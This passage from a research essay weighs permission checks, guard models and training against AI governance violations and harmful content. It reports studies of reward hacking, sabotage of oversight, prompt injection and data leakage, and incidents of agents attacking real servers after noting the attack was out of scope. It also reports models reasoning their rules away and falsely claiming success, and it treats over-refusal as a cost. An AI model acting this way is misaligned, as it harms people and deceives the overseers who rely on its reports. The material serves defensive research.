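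Both sides can cite this finding. Learning that cheating was rewarded made the model behave worse in both conversation and agentic work, as the single-problem view predicts. Safety training then fixed its behavior in conversation but not in agentic tasks, which is a practical reason to treat the problems separately. But this split is between chat and agentic tasks, not between content harms and governance violations, and it may have occurred only because the safety training included no agentic tasks.

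Other studies found that cheating spread less to other kinds of misbehavior. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on real coding tasks that it could exploit. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned the way models trained on bad advice did.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025. They trained copies of it on a short constitution with five rules, including one to avoid harm and one never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded the copies for breaking one of those two rules.

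Rewarding cheating raised the original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible coding tasks from 3 to 38 percent. Extreme misalignment in written answers stayed near zero, and harmful actions in a simulated agentic test rose only slightly. Another experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. This raised the original model's rate of harmful answers to new disguised requests from 8 to 82 percent, and every model, with or without a constitution, took harmful actions more often in the agentic test. In this model, training for dangerous text affected actions more clearly than training for rule-breaking affected text.

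Khursheed and colleagues also came close to testing the chat-based repair. While they rewarded the models for cheating on code, they spent about a quarter of each training step on questions about the constitution and rewarded answers that followed its rules. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric. The models cheated just as much on the coding tasks. But on text-only tasks that invited cheating, the models trained on a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model. They seem to have followed the rules they learned in conversation more closely on those tasks than in coding.

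This is a demanding test of the repair, since the coding tasks rewarded the opposite behavior at the same time. The test involved only one fairly small model, but its result agrees with the Anthropic finding that an agent's good answers about a rule don't reliably predict whether it will follow the rule.

Agents can also become worse at respecting permissions without learning anything malicious. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use. The rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a test scenario rose from 4.6 percent to about 24 percent, and filtering harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference. Training on records that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5 percent, which is more than half of the increase. The fine-tuned models never schemed in a separate test, so this looks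 like a fairly specific failure rather than a sign that the models had become broadly hostile.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A model can avoid a false output by answering "I don't know" and a dangerous one by refusing the request. If the same internal mechanism produces both responses, false and dangerous outputs might share a remedy even if they don't share a cause.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In a typical set, one request is about something that doesn't exist, so the model cannot know the answer. A second has nearly the same wording but is about something real and sensitive, such as a private person's phone number. The other two are harmless, answerable versions. The study tested three open-weight models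 from 2024, each in its original form and after extra training in both kinds of refusal.

The researchers calculated one refusal direction for ignorance and another for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the cosine between them was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). These models therefore refuse in mostly the same way for both reasons.

Classifiers transferred better from safety refusals to ignorance refusals than the reverse. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless versions also identified ignorance refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, about as well as it did safety refusals. A classifier trained on ignorance refusals had an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.50. The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the final layers, where ignorance refusals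 were associated with words about availability and safety refusals with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

This supports a shared remedy more than a shared cause. The data include only requests that all six models handled correctly, so they contain no failures to explain. When a model invents a fact, the failure usually occurs earlier, when the model doesn't detect that it lacks the answer. Strengthening its tendency to refuse doesn't correct that failure, and adding either direction to the activations generally made the models decline more of the harmless requests as well.

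Some of the "safety" refusals also depend on permission, since sharing a private phone number is improper only when the recipient has no right to it. The study groups these with refusals of dangerous requests, so it can't show whether the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model.

### What bad training leaves unexplained

Nearly all the evidence for a common cause comes from models' written answers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) lists the question sets of the original evaluation, which cover creative writing, medical advice, vulnerable users and factual questions under instructions that permit or forbid lying. None requires an agent to finish a harmless task without touching something it must leave alone. Domingues and colleagues include questions about independence from human oversight, and bad training shifted those answers by about 0.24. But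 a model can write that it should be free of oversight without exceeding any permission, and the models that broke rules in documents had often written those rules down correctly first.

In the missing experiment, researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on bad advice and run it through the harmless tasks of *Unfinished-Bench*. They would train another copy to ignore document rules on harmless tasks and measure its dangerous and false answers. If each kind of training raised both governance violations and content harms, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

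Even a positive result would not show what share of failures a single cause explains. A malicious persona could cause every kind of failure in models that have one, while most failures in other models could still have other causes.

Unaltered models show few signs of a single cause behind both governance violations and content harms. Before the bad training, the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested expressed hostility to humans in fewer than 1 percent of their answers, yet they hallucinated in 18 to 46 percent. The hallucination questions were chosen to be difficult, so the hallucination rates do not reflect everyday use.

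Rule-breaking on harmless tasks doesn't seem to come from a hostile character. A character that enjoyed breaking rules would have no reason to break rules in documents but follow the same rules when the user stated them, as Gemma 4 31B mostly did. If the model instead gives too little weight to documents, that would have no obvious effect on whether it explains how to make a weapon.

The model's character doesn't cause failures that come from a missing access rule or a gap in its knowledge of drugs. Better values would help a little in both cases, because a careful model asks before it acts and admits doubt, but they can't supply the missing rule or the correct dose.

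The shared cause could also arise outside the laboratory, because developers can reward bad behaviour by accident. For example, a coding task with a weak test rewards cheating. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training could be one factor behind recent incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In another, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

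These agents had the rule and acted against it, so a missing rule does not explain what they did. The fourth premise, that causes affecting only one kind of failure outweigh the shared ones, is therefore most plausible for honest errors and for rules the model never received. It is weakest for agents that recognise a limit and then justify breaking it, because the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on a constitution did the same when they wrote dangerous text. In 92 percent of their harmful answers to the disguised requests, they first reasoned that their rules did not apply.

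## What permission checks and guard models each stop

Software outside the model can stop an agent that knows a rule and breaks it anyway, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Permission checks apply written rules to tool calls, while guard models label text or actions using what they learned in training. If governance violations and content harms need separate fixes, a permission check should mainly reduce governance violations, and a guard model that checks written replies should mainly reduce content harms.

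### One tool call, step by step

A patient signs in to the hospital's website and asks the assistant for her test results. The model produces a tool call to open medical record 4471. Before the record opens, the permission check goes through five steps:

1. It reads the patient's identity from the login session and ignores anything the model has written about who is asking, because a user may have deceived the model.
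2. It confirms that 4471 is a valid record number.
3. It looks up the rule for this tool, which is that a patient's session may open only that patient's record.
4. It compares the patient number in the session with the one on the record. If they match, the hospital's software opens the record and passes it to the model. Otherwise the model receives an error message.
5. It logs the caller, the call, the rule and the decision.

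Koch allows for three other decisions: asking a human, rewriting the call, and letting it through but logging it.

Even the log can lose records. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested software that checks the commands an agent runs on a computer. When two processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared, and when eight did, 31.32 percent disappeared. Making the processes take turns prevented the losses but made each write take about four and a half times as long.

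If every route to the records passes through a correctly written check, the model cannot open another patient's record, whatever it concludes and whatever a prompt injection tells it to do. That certainty covers only part of what can go wrong:

| What the assistant tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open another patient's record | Stopped | The patient numbers differ |
| Use a prescribing tool that staff left connected | Stopped | Patients' sessions have no right to prescribe |
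| Send the patient's record to a clinic because of hidden instructions in a letter | Passes | She may send her own record to clinics |
| Give correct medical advice that the hospital has forbidden | Passes | There is no tool call to check |
| Tell the patient to take a weekly drug every day | Passes | There is no tool call to check |
| Enter the wrong dose in a permitted order | Passes | The rule covers who may order, not how much |

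The first four cases are governance violations, and the permission check misses the third and fourth. In the third case, the call is permitted and comes from the right session, but the check has no information about what prompted it. The hospital could fix this with a confirmation button that only the patient can press. The fourth case is harder to stop because software would have to judge whether a reply counts as medical advice. Comparing the order with the prescription would catch the sixth case if the correct dose is on file.

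Koch looks for a precise rule that takes little ethical judgement to apply, facts that software can look up in advance, and harms that are hard to undo. Koch adds that checks work best when designers have already limited what the agent can reach. The hospital would do better to disconnect the prescribing tool than to rely on blocking every call to it.

### McCann's argument for structural checks

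In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann argues that only checks built into an AI system's structure can guarantee control over what it does. McCann works for Mashin, which builds such a system, so the argument supports the company's product, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The first premise is that every system that acts has two boundaries, one around everything it can do and one around everything its rules cover. Different teams usually set them, so they rarely match. An agent might have a filter on its outgoing email but none on its web browser, although it could send data through either. The same filter might search for credit card numbers that the agent has no way to obtain. McCann calls a rule like this "theater" because it covers something the system cannot do.

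The second premise is that no general method can close the gap by analysing the agent's program to determine whether it will ever break a rule. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Let φᵢ be the function that program *i* computes, and let Q be any property that some of these functions have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every *i*, whether φᵢ has Q.

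No checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a forbidden record. Suppose one could. For any program P that never touches records, we could write a new program that runs P and then opens a forbidden record if P finishes. Checking the new program would determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every such program.

McCann's third premise is that a different design avoids the problem by separating computing from acting. The agent's program may compute anything, but it can only affect the outside world by producing a structured description of a requested action. A single piece of software then carries out the action or blocks it. That software only has to check whether the description comes with the required permission, which it can always do without predicting the program's behavior. Every action the system can take then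 passes through a check, so the two boundaries coincide.

McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves properties of this design in Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Let *h* be the software that carries out requests, and let G(*h*) be the same software wrapped in checks. For each request, G(*h*) checks the trust level, the permission and the stage of the work, then runs any checks the operator has added. If all of them pass, it calls *h*, records what happened and returns the result. If any fails, it never returns. The safety theorem states that

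gov_safe(false, interp(G(*h*), *t*))

holds for every *h* and every program *t*. Here "interp" runs the program, "false" means that the run starts without any authorisation, and "gov_safe" means that no outside action occurs before a check has authorised it.

McCann's final step is to compare this design with content filtering. The theorem holds for any software *h*, including software with a content filter. But some programs that have a content filter and no permission checks take unauthorised actions. McCann concludes that structural governance "strictly subsumes" content governance.

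### What the theorem leaves out

The proofs are correct, but they establish less than "subsumes" suggests. The definition of gov_safe covers only whether a check authorised each action, not what any text contains, so a system that told every patient to take ten times the right dose would satisfy it.

The asymmetry also depends on which definition of safety we start with. Suppose we called a system safe if no harmful text ever reached a reader. A perfect content filter around any system would guarantee that, and a permission check would not. By the same reasoning, content governance would subsume structural governance. The two differ in practice because nobody has a perfect content filter, whereas comparing two patient numbers is easy. That is a good reason to use permission checks where they apply, but it doesn't show that they stop harmful text.

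McCann's main theorem, on transparency, is that if the checks allow everything a run requests, the governed system returns exactly the same result as the ungoverned one. McCann presents this as an advantage because the checks don't take away any of the system's abilities. In the hospital, it also means that the checks let a wrong dose through unchanged. McCann accepts that content needs other methods and describes the two kinds of governance as complementary.

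Rice's theorem also proves less about filters than *The Two Boundaries* suggests. The theorem concerns everything an arbitrary program might ever do, whereas a filter checks one finished reply. McCann lists the failure of content filters among the theorem's consequences, but later concedes that the theorem doesn't apply to them because they check outputs one at a time. The paper then argues that nobody can formally specify what makes ordinary language harmful, private or false. This is plausible, but it is a claim about our ability to describe language, so it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, and it leaves open how good a filter can get.

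McCann is on firmer ground in pointing out that small gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1 percent chance of falling outside its coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 actions does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 1,000 actions, the chance that at least one goes unmonitored is 99.996 percent. Unmonitored actions are usually harmless, so this is not the chance of a violation.

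The guarantee also depends on the rules being right. McCann acknowledges that the system will enforce a bad policy faithfully. If the hospital's list still gives a former carer access to a patient's record, the check will allow that access every time. Developers would also have to rebuild most existing agent frameworks, because those frameworks let programs act directly. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the median step on Mashin's system took 0.23 milliseconds with governance and 0.24 without it.

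### Guard models and their errors

When a user describes a task in ordinary language, nobody can list in advance every tool call it authorises, so a permission check cannot decide which calls to allow. Ge therefore gives the task and the proposed call to a guard model, a language model called the judge, and instructs it to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. If someone asks for a summary of meeting notes and the agent proposes to download a program, the judge should block the call even though no written rule mentions it.

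Other guards score each call and block those above a threshold the operator chooses. Ge also tried a small general-purpose language model as a guard of this kind. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless call 88 percent of the time in English, but at the threshold used it caught only 8.1 percent of attacks, with no false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught many more attacks but also blocked some harmless calls.

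The test set had 1,081 tool calls, which GPT-4o-mini generated in Chinese and then translated into English. These results are for the Chinese version and exclude a separate set of malicious plug-ins. All of these judges now have successors.

| Judge | Attacks caught | Harmless calls blocked | Correct alarms if half of calls are attacks | Correct alarms if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 34.1% | 73.9% | 2.8% |
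| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% | 9.7% | 91.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 32.8% |

The last two columns differ so much because of the base rate, the share of all calls that are attacks. If *c* is the share of attacks caught, *f* the share of harmless calls blocked and π the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

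*c*π / (*c*π + *f*(1 − π))

If GPT-4o-mini judged 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 were attacks, it would catch 930 attacks and miss 70. It would also block 3,168 of the 99,000 harmless calls, or 3.2 percent. Only 22.7 percent of its 4,098 alarms would be correct, even though it would allow nearly 97 percent of harmless calls.

The 22.7 percent belongs to GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, although Ge attributes it in one passage to the best local judge, meaning one that an organisation can run on its own computers. The best single local judge was Qwen2.5-14B, at 9.3 percent.

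If 1 percent of calls are attacks, GPT-4o-mini would have to block no more than about one harmless call in 1,000 for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct. That is roughly a thirtieth of the rate at which it actually blocks harmless calls. The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and real attacks may be rarer. If one call in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 345 would be correct.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because they make some of the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, the system blocks a call only if both judges do. With independent errors, it would have wrongly blocked about 1.1 percent of harmless calls (34.1 percent of 3.2 percent), but it blocked 1.9 percent.

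The judges also did worse on attacks designed to mislead them. Of 30 such attacks that Ge wrote by hand, the three judges tested caught between 50 and 63 percent. The sample is small, but real attackers will also try to mislead the guard model.

The same arithmetic applies to a guard that checks replies for weapons instructions, since such replies are rare in ordinary use. It doesn't apply to a permission check that compares two patient numbers, because that check never flags anything that follows its rule. A guard with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm leads to a second look instead of a silent block. Ge recommends human review or automatic reversal.

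### One guard for words and actions

If one guard model could reliably detect both governance violations and content harms, the practical case for separate mitigations would be weaker. Two papers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, *AgentDoG* (2026) and its successor *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), present guards designed to detect both. These guards read a whole run, including the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the replies, and label it unsafe if any step was unsafe. They can also classify the risk source, failure mode and harm, using the categories of *ATBench*.

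The first paper tested guards on an earlier version of that benchmark, which had 250 unsafe and 250 safe runs. Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8 percent of the unsafe runs and Llama Guard 4 caught 16.4 percent, and neither flagged any safe runs. PolyGuard caught 87.6 percent of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 40 percent of the safe ones. The smallest AgentDoG model caught 95.6 percent and flagged about 10 percent of the safe runs.

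The unsafe runs included both governance violations and content harms, and the Llama Guard models must have missed most of both. Their poor results therefore don't show that content filters fail specifically on governance violations. *AgentDoG* attributes much of the problem to the models' training on short conversations, which differ greatly from long records of tool use.

AgentDoG scored well partly because the same method generated its training data and the test, though with different tools. On the later version of *ATBench*, which has 1,000 runs, the same model's accuracy fell from 92.8 to 64.0 percent. The corresponding AgentDoG 1.5 model reached 72.4 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 73.7. AgentDoG 1.5 caught 80.3 percent of unsafe runs and flagged about 35 percent of safe ones (calculated from the published rates). Many of the safe runs contain a risk that the agent handled correctly, so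 the guard would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary work.

The guards were much better at tracing a risk to its source than at naming what the agent did wrong:

| Guard and test | Source of the risk | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 500 runs | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 1,000 runs | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |

An operator often cannot tell from the guard's output whether a run involved an unauthorised action or false or dangerous text, because the failure mode is the label that separates them. The guard can still stop the run, but the operator needs another way to decide whether to change a permission or correct the content. Both papers' main results also give a single catch rate for all unsafe runs, so a guard could reach 80 percent by catching nearly every forbidden call and half of the false statements, or the reverse.

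*AgentDoG 1.5* also tested the guard on a working agent, built with OpenClaw and the model GLM-5.1. The guard read each run just before the agent sent its final reply, and could withhold the reply. These are the numbers of unsafe replies that still got through:

| Test | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies reporting a harmful financial action | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
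| Replies leaking hidden instructions or tool details | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Replies with private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Most of these failures are disclosures, which are governance violations that happen in text. A permission check on tool calls would miss a reply that reveals hidden instructions the model already has, so the guard covers cases the check doesn't. Llama Guard, built to filter content, more than halved unsafe replies in the third test but had no effect in the second. The comparison doesn't include how often replies were wrongly withheld, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking acceptable ones.

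Checking only the final reply has two drawbacks. The guard writes out its analysis before deciding, which takes about 8 to 10 seconds per reply according to the published timings, compared with about a tenth of a second or less for Llama Guard. More importantly, the agent's tool calls have already run by then, so if it has paid a false invoice, withholding the confirmation won't recover the money. *AgentDoG 1.5* therefore included only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm, and it recommends adding checks on tool calls and human approval for high-risk actions.

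### Layers in practice

Ge combined the judge with three other layers: a sandbox that isolates the agent's code, signed permission tokens for messages between agents, and a log that nobody can alter. In a test of 50 malicious and 50 harmless tool calls, the full system caught 48 of the malicious calls and blocked 8 of the harmless ones. The judge made all of these blocks, so the test provides no evidence that the other three layers add protection. It does show that the layers can run together with little delay, since the other three added about 18 milliseconds.

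Jing measured more of the layers separately. The benchmark has 313 cases for an agent that can run commands and change files. These are the results for 117 disguised versions of forbidden actions, as the researcher added protections:

| Protection | Disguised actions that succeeded | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
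| Full set of checks and approvals | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The checks alone let through almost a third of the disguised actions, so they are far less reliable than the hospital's record check. A medical record has one number, but people can write the same computer command in many ways, and a rule that filters commands has to recognise all of them, which is much the same problem a content filter has. The sandbox limits which files the agent can change, however it words the command. This supports the part of McCann's argument about structured requests and enforcement outside the model.

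The sandbox also caused all 6 denials among the 54 harmless tasks. The checks had allowed those tasks, but the sandbox permitted changes in fewer folders. Aligning the two sets of rules should therefore recover some of the lost usefulness.

The 7.7 percent comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the relevant commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6 percent) took effect, but the model had predicted none of those 5. The study also counts a request for human approval as if the agent had approved it itself. That is a reasonable worst case for an unattended agent, but too pessimistic where someone reviews requests.

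Jing compared these layers with simply instructing a model to seek approval before anything dangerous. On a smaller sample of disguised actions, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra all of them. Newer Claude and GPT models have since been released. These rates count requests for approval as permission, which probably affects GPT-6 Astra's rate a great deal, since it asked for approval in 32.7 percent of its responses. A more basic problem was that the models answered inconsistently. When Jing repeated a case five times with randomness set to the minimum, all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

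Building the checks was also error-prone. Tests that ran the commands revealed four defects that design review had missed, including one that let an agent use the same approval twice. Another made the software deny legitimate requests, so a partial failure looked like stricter enforcement. McCann's proofs apply to an abstract design, so they would not rule out mistakes like these in a company's own code. McCann did compare an implementation with the formal design on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests and reports no disagreements.

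### Effects on the failure a control does not target

Jing's study measured how permission checks and sandboxing affect governance violations. It did not measure their effect on false or dangerous text, so that entry in the mitigation table has to rely on other evidence.

By McCann's transparency theorem, permission checks have exactly zero effect on content harms in runs where they allow every call. Blocking a call could reduce or increase those harms. It can keep an assistant from quoting a dose from the wrong record, but some of the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested falsely reported success on tasks that the software had blocked, an error that would not have occurred without the check. A hospital that adds a permission check should therefore also test what its assistant tells patients after the check blocks a call.

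The cells for guard models depend mostly on what the guard reads and what its developers trained it to detect. A filter for toxic replies should have little effect on payments, while Ge's judge is meant to stop unauthorised calls and does not assess whether a reply is true. Developers can therefore aim guard models at either problem. Permission checks are less flexible. They suit most rules about records and payments but only a few content harms, such as a dose that contradicts the prescription on file.

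Filling in all four cells would also require counting the harmless tasks that fail, because a guard that flags a third of safe runs could reduce both kinds of failure just by stopping the assistant from working.

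## Whether one kind of training reduces both

Permission checks and guard models act after a model has chosen its words or tool call. Training changes how the model chooses, so it is the mitigation most likely to reduce both governance violations and content harms. If one kind of training reduced both so much that a dedicated mitigation for each would add little, the sixth premise would be false.

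### Harm with and without a tool call

Training that only discourages tool calls can look safer than it is. Nawal and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models from 2024 a tool that fetches web pages, then asked them for help with 296 harmful tasks. Each request included the address of a real page on the subject. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, whether or not the model had opened the page, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. This divides the total harm into a part that follows a tool call and a part that does not:

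P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B opened the page for only 23 of the 296 requests, and all 23 replies were harmful. Counting only harm after a tool call would give a rate of 7.8 percent. But the model also gave harmful answers from memory to 176 of the other 273 requests, which brings the total to 199 of 296, or 67.2 percent. For the other six models, harmful answers given without opening the page add only about 3 points on average.

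Making few tool calls was an advantage in *Mind the GAP*, where the call itself was usually forbidden, but it gave almost no protection in this study, because the harm was in the answer. The tool could only read pages, so opening one didn't violate any permissions, and the study measures dangerous output but not governance violations.

To find out what makes a model hold back, the researchers replaced parts of 147 requests with neutral wording. Neutralising the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", raised the rate of calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for neutralising the topic and 7 for removing details such as "step by step". Six of the models also opened the page almost every time a request on the same topic had a protective or educational purpose. Apart from Mistral-7B, these models seem to react mainly to what the user wants done.

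Combining a safety warning in the system prompt with a stricter description of the tool reduced the average rate of tool calls on harmful requests from 57 to 43 percent across six models, though the rate rose slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Training on written refusals

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. These are the shares of requests for which each model opened the page:

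| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three models made fewer calls on harmful requests, with drops of 61.5, 54.8 and 19.6 points, and still opened the page for nearly all harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also improved on harmful requests, but it stopped opening the page for almost a fifth of harmless ones. The last three runs failed outright. Qwen produced repeated tool-call text, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool.

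A separate experiment supports the idea that refusing in words and refusing to call a tool are connected in some models. Steering along a refusal direction calculated without tools reduced calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen. The effects of refusal training ranked the first three models in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers trained each of the seven models with only one random seed and used the same settings for all of them.

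So training models to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce harmful tool calls, at least in some small models. But harmful text answers and harmful tool calls are the same kind of failure. The training taught models to recognise harmful requests, so we should expect it to do little about rule-breaking on harmless tasks. The published results are also call rates, which by the study's formula leave out any harmful answers the trained models wrote without making a call.

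### Training on the order of instructions

A more promising approach is to train a model to follow whichever rules have authority, whatever they are about. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way in *IH-Challenge*. The system message had the most authority, followed by the developer, the user and tool results.

They define the order with sets of replies. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Starting from the top, the set of acceptable replies is

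Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a hospital's system message forbids medical advice. A patient who asks for a reply in Spanish narrows the acceptable replies further. If the patient asks for medical advice, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the patient's request.

Each training task consists of a simple instruction from a higher level, a blank for a message from a lower one, and a short Python program that checks the reply. For example, the instruction might forbid revealing a certain PIN, and the program would search the reply for that number. During training, a second language model without safety training fills in the blank with an attack. It receives feedback on whether the attack worked against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and can revise it a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini then receives a reward if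 its reply passes the check. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that code can grade because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language-model judge.

A model could pass many such tasks by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". One of the four kinds of task therefore contains harmless requests worded to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions say is not confidential. Refusing these counts as a failure.

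| Test | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Resisting prompt injection and instruction conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Answering harmless requests that resemble the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Answering harmless requests in TensorTrust, a password game | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat answers compared with those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |

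The best evidence that one kind of training can reduce both problems comes from a model trained mostly on tasks about formats, banned words and secrets. The model became better at ignoring injected instructions to send malicious emails and at declining dangerous requests. Its unsafe behaviour on a set of difficult, safety-sensitive conversations fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent.

However, the trained model's dangerous output fell to 0.7 percent only when its system message contained a safety policy for the relevant category, such as harassment or personal data. GPT-5-Mini was less safe even with the same policy, so the training did matter. But it improved the model's obedience to a written policy, which somebody still had to write. In effect, the method applies the objection that every content harm breaks a rule. It makes dangerous output a breach of the system message and then trains the model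 not to commit such breaches. It is unlikely to reduce false output in the same way, because a model that does not have the correct dose cannot obey an instruction to state it.

A model that refuses more requests can easily appear to have improved on both problems. In an ablation that left the harmless tasks out of training, the model resisted slightly more attacks and was slightly safer, but its score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

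The order of authority also raises a problem for agents that learn their rules by reading. A company's payment policy usually reaches an agent as the result of a tool call, which has the lowest authority. If a user asks for a payment that the policy forbids, an agent that applies the order literally would obey the user. A sensible model would infer that a user who tells it to consult the policy also wants it to follow the policy, but none of the four kinds of task teaches this. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents already broke rules in documents far more often than rules stated by the user, and training on the order of instructions could make that worse. Testing GPT-5-Mini on *Unfinished-Bench* before and after this training would show whether it does. In the meantime, a company can copy its most important rules into the system message.

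Some conflicts between levels also matter more than others. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five levels, from the platform's own policy (level 0) to tool results (level 4). They trained it on pairs of replies, one obeying the higher level and one the lower. Their method demands a larger gap between the two replies when the violation is more serious:

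δ = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i)

i is the level that should take precedence, j is the level that conflicts with it, k is the number of levels and α sets the scale. With five levels, a tool result that contradicts the platform's policy has a δ of 16α, while one that contradicts the user has a δ of α. The trained model followed the correct level more often than a model trained with equal weights, and it refused harmless requests half as often.

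### Penalising broken rules

The most direct way to train against governance violations is to subtract points for them. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent can score higher by breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent completes computing jobs using an outside service and may make only a limited number of requests to it. Nothing stops the agent from exceeding the limit, and extra requests let it finish more work. Shen verified that each task has an acceptable solution within the rules and that at least one rule-breaking solution scores higher than every permitted one.

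One copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, trained on the task reward alone. Another lost λ points whenever code found a violation anywhere in the record of its run. If V_s is the highest reward available by breaking the rules and V_c the highest available within them, obeying is the better strategy only when

λ > V_s − V_c

Shen set λ to 1. Under a restricted limit, the untrained model broke the rule in 27.1 percent of runs, the model trained on task reward alone in 75.0 percent and the penalised model in 8.3 percent. When Shen raised the limit, the penalised model used the extra requests, which suggests it was not simply more timid. It then scored 0.965 for work done, compared with 0.834 for the untrained model and 0.999 for the model trained on task reward alone.

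Rewarding useful work can increase governance violations even when the instructions state the rule. In another experiment, the reward conflicted with the rule in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model committed violations that earned more than any permitted run could in 97.9 percent of restricted runs.

Shen also tested whether obedience carries over to a different kind of rule. Two copies trained only on a software repair task, where the shortcut is to change the checks or publish an out-of-date report. Shen then tested them on dividing a budget between periods without exceeding an authorised total, a task that neither had seen in training:

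| Budget task | Untrained | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, restricted budget | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| All violations, restricted budget | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Work done, larger authorised budget | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.646 |

Training on reward alone made the model worse at the budget task, and most of the fall from 45.2 to 27.4 percent came from the penalty preventing that damage. The penalised model committed 17 profitable violations in 62 runs and the untrained model committed 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Their total numbers of violations were the same. Comparing training with and without the penalty still has practical value, since a company that trains agents to do useful work has to choose between the two.

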